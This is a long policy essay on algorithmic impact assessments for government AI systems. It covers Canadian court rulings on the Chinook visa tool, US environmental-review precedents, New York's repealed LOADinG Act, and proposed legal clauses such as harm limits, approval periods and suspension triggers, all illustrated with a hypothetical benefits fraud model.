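The case is a good argument for keeping written assessments. If the benefits agency's file contained a lawyer's warning that it could not withhold payments because of a score, that warning might help claimants more than any error rate. The case could also discourage officials from writing such warnings down, which is a reason to require them to record legal advice before launch.

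### Software-assisted visa refusals in Canada

The Canadian cases concern individual refusals, most of them by officers who used Chinook, the immigration department's spreadsheet tool. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) traces the courts' approach to a 2023 case, *Haghshenas*. The judge held that an officer's use of AI does not affect whether a refusal is reasonable. An applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error, such as ignored evidence or inadequate reasons.

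Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who wanted to study management in Canada, won her case without making that connection. The officer who refused her application doubted that the course was a logical step in her career, even though she had explained in detail in the application how it would help her run a production business. In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), the Federal Court of Canada set the refusal aside because the officer had not dealt with that evidence, and sent the application to a different officer.

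Her lawyers had also argued that the court could not properly review the decision, because the department deletes the working notes and spreadsheets that Chinook produces. They asked the court to stop presuming that officers who use the tool have read all the evidence. The judge rejected both arguments. He found that Chinook only rearranged information from her file, and he could see the officer's error from the written reasons.

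He was less comfortable about future cases. Some files contain "risk indicators", warnings based on patterns the department found in earlier applications. Mehrara's file had none, but if one had influenced the officer, the court might have needed to see it. He wrote that deleting all this material every day "may not reflect best practice".

Later applicants have had no more success in challenging the software itself. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* reports that in *Pjetracaj*, a 2025 case, the court required "clear evidence" that Chinook had made a decision unfair or unreasonable. There was no evidence that the officer had used it. Karas (2026) notes in *AI and accountability* that applicants have to prove a tool's effect but often cannot get the information they would need. Mehrara's side filed a 1,105-page affidavit by William Tao, the lawyer and researcher who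 has studied these systems, but the judge gave no weight to the parts he considered argument.

The lack of information counted against the police in *Bridges* but against the applicants in the Chinook cases, mainly because the legal duties differed. The British equality duty requires an authority to find out about possible bias, whereas the Canadian judges were reviewing whether an officer's reasons fitted the evidence. That kind of review works well for a badly reasoned refusal, but it can do little for someone whose application the visa triage system moved to a slower queue, because the system gives no reasons for a judge to review.

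The department still uses Chinook, and an applicant who wins in court usually gets only a new decision. Tao therefore recommends writing procedural protections into immigration legislation, so that the department has to get the process right before anyone sues.

### What environmental law permits

US courts have decided cases about environmental impact statements for more than fifty years, so environmental law is the best guide to how far courts can enforce a procedural duty. In 1989 the Supreme Court reviewed the Forest Service's approval of a ski resort in Washington State. The agency's impact statement acknowledged that the resort could harm the area's mule deer. According to AASHTO, an association of state transport officials, many of the mitigation measures were only suggestions for state and local governments. An appeals court had ruled that the agency must develop the necessary mitigation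 before it granted the permit.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An impact statement need not include a final, detailed mitigation plan or a worst-case analysis, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Court wrote that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency under a similar duty could record that its benefits model flags too many recent immigrants, describe some possible remedies, and launch the model unchanged.

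Courts also defer to the agency on what to study. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeals court had annulled the approval, partly because the environmental impact statement did not say enough about the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. It held that courts owe agencies substantial deference, and that the agency did not have to study projects separate in time or place from the railway. The Court repeated that the law "does not mandate particular results". Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that even a flawed statement does not always require a court to cancel the approval.

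The ruling does not bind courts outside the United States or apply to AI assessments. But a judge who took the same approach might accept an assessment that covered only which families the model flagged and left out how officials treated them afterwards. That treatment caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefit affair.

### How procedure still changes decisions

The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a challenger under the National Environmental Policy Act. It also criticises some lower courts for turning the law into a "powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects". A lawsuit can affect a project even if it fails, so both points can be true.

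The main reason is delay. In 2024 the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permits, studied 387 environmental review cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, but on average 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal. Investors may leave in that time, or the developer may offer changes to settle the case. The developers in the 1989 case won in the Supreme Court but never built the ski resort, though they also faced many other obstacles.

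Delay can also give an agency time to change its mind. James Watkins, the US energy secretary, told Congress in 1992 that environmental review had kept his department from rushing into the wrong technology for a new military reactor. *Making Bureaucracies Think*, Serge Taylor's 1984 study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, concluded that impact statements gave environmental specialists inside the agencies more influence, partly because outsiders could criticise the statements and sue.

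This evidence shows more clearly that procedure can change projects than that it improves them, since a long delay can stop a good railway as easily as a bad one. The evidence also comes from cases that people chose to appeal, which are probably more contentious than most.

Software is harder to delay through a lawsuit than a railway is. A developer cannot build a railway in secret, and objectors usually hear of it years before it opens. The benefits agency could switch on its model overnight, and by the time anyone sued, it would already have investigated thousands of applicants. A lawsuit would have comparable leverage only if the agency had to publish its assessment well before launch.

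### What a wrongly flagged applicant could win

If the model flags an honest single mother and the agency withholds €1,800 from her for ten weeks before paying in full, the legal claims she could bring would depend on the country.

| Claim | What she must prove | What she could win |
|---|---|---|
| The agency wrote no DPIA, or a plainly inadequate one (EU and Britain) | What the agency wrote, and when | A declaration, possibly a halt until the agency writes a proper one, and compensation for any harm the breach caused |
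| The agency never checked for bias (Britain) | That it failed to take reasonable steps to find out | A declaration, which puts pressure on the agency to run tests |
| The model discriminates indirectly | Error rates that show a disadvantage for women or another protected group; the agency can then try to justify the gap | Compensation, and possibly an order to change or stop the model |
| The agency refused or delayed payment unreasonably | That its reasons do not fit her evidence, or that it had no good reason for the delay | A new decision, or an order to decide |
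| No law allows the agency to withhold money because of a score | How the agency used the score, and what the law says | Her money with interest, and probably an end to the practice for everyone |
| Officials committed misfeasance | That they knew of, or recklessly ignored, both the illegality and the likely harm | Damages, possibly including an extra sum to punish the agency |

The AI Act gives an EU applicant no express right to sue the agency over a missing fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so national law would determine whether a court would hear her case.

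Her direct financial loss is small, about €17 in interest on €1,800 for ten weeks at 5% a year. If all 700 wrongly flagged applicants had the same loss, the total would be about €12,000, which might not pay for one expert witness. Damages for distress, or for an eviction that followed the missed payment, could be far higher, but she would have to prove that the agency's breach caused the harm.

The discrimination claim could win her both compensation and a change to the model, but it depends on error rates that only the agency can calculate. In Britain, she could first claim that the agency never checked for bias. If she won and the agency then ran the tests, the results could support a discrimination claim, though she would have to bring it before the deadline.

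She should also sue with other applicants, including some whose payments are still on hold. The agency has already paid her, so if she sued alone it could argue, as the Australian government did against Masterton, that the court has nothing left to decide. That argument would be less likely to end a joint case.

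## Rules that tie an assessment to an outcome

The mother whose €1,800 came ten weeks late would have a simpler case if the law set a limit on harm in advance. She could point to a figure in the agency's own assessment and ask a judge to stop the model, without first proving unlawful discrimination. Legislators have at least six ways to attach such a consequence to a finding, but few have used them, and an agency could get around each one.

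### A limit on harm

For the hypothetical benefits model, a limit might read:

> The agency must not use the model if the rate of needless investigations in any listed group is more than 1.5 times the rate among other applicants.

The table applies this limit to four ways of choosing 1,000 files from 20,000 applications.

| How the agency chooses files | Frauds caught | Honest applicants investigated | Share of recent immigrants investigated needlessly | Share of everyone else | Within the limit? |
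|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 300 | 700 | 14% | 2.3% | No |
| Retrained model, plus 200 random files | 250 | 750 | 6.5% | 3.4% | No |
| Comparison of declared income with tax records, plus 200 random files | 230 | 770 | About 4% | About 4% | Yes |
| Random choice only | 50 | 950 | About 5% | About 5% | Yes |

Under this limit, the agency would have to use the income comparison or no model at all.

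New York State enacted a rule like this in December 2024 as part of the LOADinG Act, a law on automated decisions. If an impact assessment found that a system "produces discriminatory or biased outcomes", the agency "shall cease any utilization, application, or function" of it, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the Act covered decisions about public assistance, and agencies would have had to repeat the assessment every two years or before any material change. StateScoop's *New York automation bill would limit state agency use of AI* describes New York as the first state to pass such legislation.

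The rule set no numerical limit on inequality. Almost any model produces unequal results on some measure, so a strict reading would have banned nearly all of them. A lenient reading was more likely because the agency wrote the assessment and could choose the measure on which its system did best.

Agencies can get around a precise figure too. With more investigators, the benefits agency could bring the retrained model within the limit by investigating about 540 more honest applicants, chosen at random. The rates of needless investigation would rise to 9.2% for recent immigrants and 6.1% for everyone else, which would lower the ratio to 1.5 without making anyone better off. The clause therefore also needs a cap on the total, such as 800 needless investigations a year.

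### Two repeals in New York

No New York agency ever had to follow the rule. The governor signed a repeal of the assessment requirement on 14 February 2025 (Byte Back, *New York LOADinG Act Amended*), about ten months before it was due to take effect. That December the state enacted a second version in almost the same words, but covering every "government agency", including local ones (Public.Law, *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 503*). Legislators repealed it two months later through *An Act to amend the state technology law* (New York State Senate, 2026).

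The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* traces this history. The institute, a conservative think tank, objects mainly to the Act's job protections, which stop public employers from using AI to displace staff or take over their existing duties. Those protections, which unions had lobbied for, survived both repeals and now cover nearly every public employer in the state. In the memorandum for the first repeal, the sponsor called some of the original provisions unnecessarily burdensome, but the governor and legislative leaders negotiated in private, so the public record does not show who objected to the assessments or why.

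The public still gets an inventory of state AI systems and lists of the automated tools that public employers use in employment decisions, though local bodies have to publish their lists only "to the extent feasible". New York therefore provides no evidence on whether a stop-use rule protects anyone. But it does show the risk of a late start date, which gave opponents time to remove the rule before any agency had built procedures around it.

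### Approval for one use and a fixed period

The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, wants the government to get permission before it uses a risky system. Its August 2026 policy paper, *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), proposes "use-case authorisation", which would limit each system to stated tasks and require a new assessment and approval for any other. A new oversight body, independent of government and industry and accountable to Parliament, could prevent a launch. For the benefits model, the clause might read:

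> The agency must not score a live application until the regulator has approved the model for choosing which files to investigate. Any other use needs a new approval.

An agency could most easily get around this rule by submitting a vague application for approval. If the regulator approved the model for "supporting benefits administration", the agency could later use the same scores to withhold payments. The agency might also call its launch a pilot, as US Immigration and Customs Enforcement did with a licence plate tool it was already using. The words "live application" in the rule prevent this, though they also make genuine pilots slower to start.

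Canada already requires ministers to approve Level IV systems, but those ministers belong to the government that wants to use them. The Open Rights Group's proposed body would not have that conflict of interest. But the paper does not specify what the body would have to find before it could refuse approval, and without a standard the body could come under pressure to approve everything.

The paper also proposes sunset clauses, under which a high-risk system would need new approval after a set period. It does not specify how long that period should be.

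> Approval ends after two years. The agency must apply for renewal six months before then and must remain able to choose files without the model.

The last requirement would keep the agency from becoming as dependent on its model as Danish schools were on Google's software.

A sunset clause also has to cover late decisions by the regulator. If approval lapses in the meantime, an agency could have to stop using a good model because of the regulator's backlog. But if approval continues indefinitely, the agency has an incentive to delay the decision by sending incomplete paperwork. A three-month extension, available only for complete applications, would deal with most cases.

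### Suspension when monitoring fails

Two years is a long time to leave a faulty model running, so the law also needs a faster trigger:

> The agency must stop using the flags on the next working day if fewer than 40 out of 200 are correct in a quarter, or if it has not published that quarter's figures within 30 days.

Without the second condition, an agency could avoid suspension by stopping its measurements. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act contains a looser suspension rule, which will apply to systems like this one from December 2027. A deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act sets no numerical threshold, so an agency can argue that it had no such reason.

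Once a rule sets a figure, the dispute shifts to what counts as a correct flag. If investigators confirmed 38 flags in a quarter, two short of the minimum, they could keep the model running by recording two unsigned forms as irregularities. The families might then have to repay money over a paperwork error, as thousands did in the Dutch childcare benefit affair. To prevent this, someone outside the programme should recheck a sample of the files before the agency publishes its figures.

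### A duty to use the less harmful version

A fifth clause would apply even to a model that stays within every limit:

> If another version would catch at least 90% as many frauds and treat groups more equally, the agency must use that version.

The income comparison catches 92% as many frauds as the retrained model, so the agency would have to use it instead. But the income comparison catches only 77% as many as the original model, so under this clause alone the agency could keep the original, which needlessly investigates recent immigrants at six times the rate for everyone else. The duty therefore works only alongside a limit on harm. An agency could also avoid the duty by never testing an alternative, so the regulator and claimants' groups should be able to name one that the agency has to test.

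California's environmental law comes close to this duty. A public agency may not approve a project that would significantly harm the environment if a feasible alternative or mitigation would substantially reduce the harm. The agency can still approve the project if it finds the alternatives infeasible and explains in writing why the benefits outweigh the remaining damage, and most evasion would occur through this exception.

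*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), written in about 2019 and reposted in January 2026, proposes a "human impact statement" that draws on California's legislation. An organisation would identify the groups its algorithm could affect and study how errors fall on each. It would then look for reasonable, less discriminatory alternatives, compare them in detail and explain its choice. Someone other than the programmers would be responsible for compliance.

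Katyal calls for a substantive commitment to accountability and non-discrimination, but her criteria require an organisation only to examine the alternatives and explain its preference, not to adopt the least harmful one. She proposed the statement as self-regulation for private companies because she saw little prospect of government action. She accepts that a full statement could take too long or cost too much, and that it could become mere procedure without firm principles behind it. The benefits agency could complete every step and still choose the retrained model, so a legislature that borrowed the idea would have to add a duty to adopt the least harmful alternative.

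### A review that applicants can start

The other five clauses rely on the agency or a regulator to notice a problem. A sixth would let the people affected force someone to look:

> If 20 applicants or a claimants' association gives reasons to suspect a breach, an outside reviewer must test the model within 60 days and publish the results.

AI Now's 2018 framework had a similar aim. IFOW's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a summary by a British research institute, describes it as helping affected communities decide "where – or if" an agency's use of a system is acceptable. British consumer law has a working equivalent. Approved consumer groups can send the competition regulator a "super-complaint" about a market, and the regulator must publish a response within 90 days.

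Mackenzie-Gray Scott objects to relying on individuals to complain, because people often cannot tell that an AI system has harmed them, and complaining takes time and money they may never recover. He accepts that complaints can play a part, but thinks the main safeguards should work without them. That is a good reason to let an association start the review, since a single mother waiting for her rent money should not have to find 19 others in the same position.

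The agency could prevent most reviews by not telling applicants that a model had flagged them. It could also pay anyone who complained and declare the matter closed, as the Australian government tried to do in the Robodebt cases. The clause should therefore require the agency to tell applicants about every flag, and require the review to continue even if the agency has paid.

### What an honest assessment can do by itself

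Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, expects less from assessments than many of their supporters do, but still considers them worthwhile. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) gives them two goals. The first is to make developers think about harm while they can still change the design. Selbst argues that this will work only in organisations that feel a social obligation, because those that merely want to comply will fill in the form and carry on as before. The second is to record what developers did and why, so that the public and later legislators can learn from it. This goal can be met even if participants are half-hearted, because regulators can learn a good deal from partial records.

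He also expects some organisations to improve over time, as responsible ones set norms that others in the industry copy. But he does not present assessments as a permanent answer. Some uses, such as facial recognition, may need stricter rules immediately, and reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, so a weak first law could be a mistake.

His argument for gathering information first applies directly to a harm limit. Nobody has established that 1.5 is the right ratio for a benefits model, so a legislature that set the figure today would be "operating partly in the dark", as he puts it. After a few years of published error rates, it could see which ratios agencies achieve.

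However, an assessment produces this knowledge only if its questions cover it. Selbst criticises Canada's questionnaire for its fixed, general questions, which cannot reveal problems that its designers did not anticipate. He would ask departments to describe their data sources, explain why they chose them and say what effects they expect. Canadian departments have been completing the questionnaire for years, but it has no scored question about how high a model's error rate is, so their answers are little help in setting a limit.

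Strict rules can also make the records worse. If a recorded ratio of 1.6 leads to a ban, the agency has a reason to test fewer groups or describe its results vaguely. In New York City, some employers paid for bias audits and then declined to post them. The best protection is to treat a missing result as a failed one, so that an agency gains nothing by skipping a test.

### When the measure drifts from the harm

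Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, raise a different problem that better records alone would not solve. They distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors measure. An environmental assessment, for example, estimates how polluted a river would be with and without a project. It may never measure the resulting harms, such as illnesses and ruined crops. Because the comparison includes a hypothetical world, they call this work "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor".

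They describe impacts as "constructed", meaning that people agree on what to measure, though the effects themselves are real. Officials need standard measures to compare systems, but an organisation may choose the ones it finds easiest to manage, and these may drift away from the harm people suffer.

A binding limit makes the choice of measure more important. The benefits agency could keep its ratio at 1.5 while every flagged family waited ten weeks for its money. If the law limited only the ratio, managers would have no reason to shorten the wait. A rule that no honest applicant may be paid more than two weeks late would address the harm more directly. The agency could comply by paying on the normal date, whatever model it used. Claimants would probably suggest that measure before a statistician did, which supports the researchers' argument that affected communities should help define impacts.

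Metcalf and colleagues do not object to binding consequences. In their view, an assessment creates accountability only if the organisation has to answer to a separate body that can demand changes. An agency that assesses its own system and then approves the assessment itself does not meet that condition. They and Selbst therefore disagree less than their emphasis suggests. A legislature could use Selbst's records to learn which limits are realistic, and Metcalf and colleagues' test would then help it determine whether those limits protect anyone.

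### The case against strict rules

A ban on a flawed model can leave people worse off. If the regulator suspended the income comparison for a year and investigators chose every file at random, they would catch 50 frauds instead of 230 and investigate 950 honest applicants instead of 770. The loss would be smaller if experienced investigators chose files better than chance. Legislators who compare a model only with a perfect system will overlook this loss.

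Waiting for approval has the same drawback. If the regulator took six months to approve the income comparison, the agency would miss about 90 more frauds and needlessly investigate about 90 more people than if it had launched at once. But if the agency used the original model for six months, it would needlessly investigate about 140 recent immigrants. The case for prior approval therefore depends on how often agencies propose models like the original, which nobody has measured.

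The Manhattan Institute argues that New York's job protections will slow adoption and sacrifice gains in productivity. A strict approval process could do the same. The institute cites a British trial in which 20,000 civil servants using an AI assistant reported saving 26 minutes a day. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites another British evaluation, by the Department for Business and Trade, which found no evidence that Microsoft Copilot improved productivity. Both studies concern general office assistants, so they are little evidence of a fraud model's value, but they are a good reason not to require a regulator's approval before every drafting tool is used.

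The direct cost of approval looks manageable if legislators require it only for high-risk uses. Canada's register lists about 160 systems in production. Even if all of them needed approval every two years, and each review took an expert 20 working days, the reviews would occupy seven or eight people full time. A shortage of qualified reviewers would probably cause more delay than a shortage of money.

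The most serious objection is that strict consequences encourage agencies to classify systems as low-risk. Some US agencies lowered their systems' ratings in the month that safeguards fell due, and agencies would have more reason to do so if a high rating could lead to a ban. Legislators can reduce this incentive by basing the duties on what a system does. A rule for "any tool that helps choose which benefit claims to investigate" would cover both the model and a spreadsheet that did the same job, whatever rating the agency gave them.

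### What changed after 107 assessments

The largest published study of assessments in practice comes from a private company. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) conducted 107 assessments at an audio-streaming platform that operates in more than 180 countries. The teams that built its recommendation and subscription systems answered more than two dozen questions, with help from trained colleagues. The researchers analysed the answers and interviewed eight engineers, managers and staff who coordinated the work.

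The teams identified plausible harms, such as recommendations that overlooked less popular artists or worked poorly in countries with little data. They also saw that fraud checks could cut off genuine subscribers, which is the closest parallel to the benefits model. The researchers report that the assessments led to better recommendations and search, less use of unnecessary data and more safety mechanisms.

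This is evidence that an organisation can change its systems without a legal threat. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the study does not report how many of the 107 assessments led to a change, or how large the changes were. The study also had no comparison group, so some teams might have made the same improvements anyway, and the researchers were evaluating assessments they had conducted themselves.

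Teams lacked time and engineers, and struggled to put the assessments ahead of other commitments until the company made them an official priority. Some had inherited old systems that few people understood. Others depended on data from teams they could not influence. Staff who saw the assessments only as "the right thing to do" were not always motivated to do them, especially if they considered them overhead. This fits Selbst's view that good faith matters, but it also shows that it needs staff time and support from managers.

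Many teams asked for stricter guidance, with acceptable thresholds for fairness measures and alerts when a system crossed one. Ashar and colleagues do not report any requests for an automatic shutdown, and an internal alert is much milder than a legal ban. Still, the requests suggest that developers do not always prefer vague rules, since a team with no threshold cannot tell when it has done enough.

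The practical obstacles probably apply to public bodies too, since a benefits agency is at least as likely to have old software, too few analysts and managers with other priorities. The platform's willingness to make changes is a less reliable guide to how an agency would respond. The platform had built most of its systems and could alter them itself, while an agency may have to negotiate with a vendor. It also had a commercial reason to act, because better recommendations keep subscribers from leaving. Someone who needs a benefit cannot go to a competitor, and a needless investigation may cost the agency very little.

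Selbst likewise limits his argument to private firms and thinks public bodies need a separate discussion. Public bodies have some advantages, since they have legal duties of fairness and do not have to make a profit. A few have also made changes after a review. Canada's immigration department, for example, added checks to its work permit system after a peer review. Amsterdam's written assessments, however, did not stop Smart Check, which the city abandoned only after a live pilot. In both cases officials chose to act, and no rule would have stopped them from carrying on.
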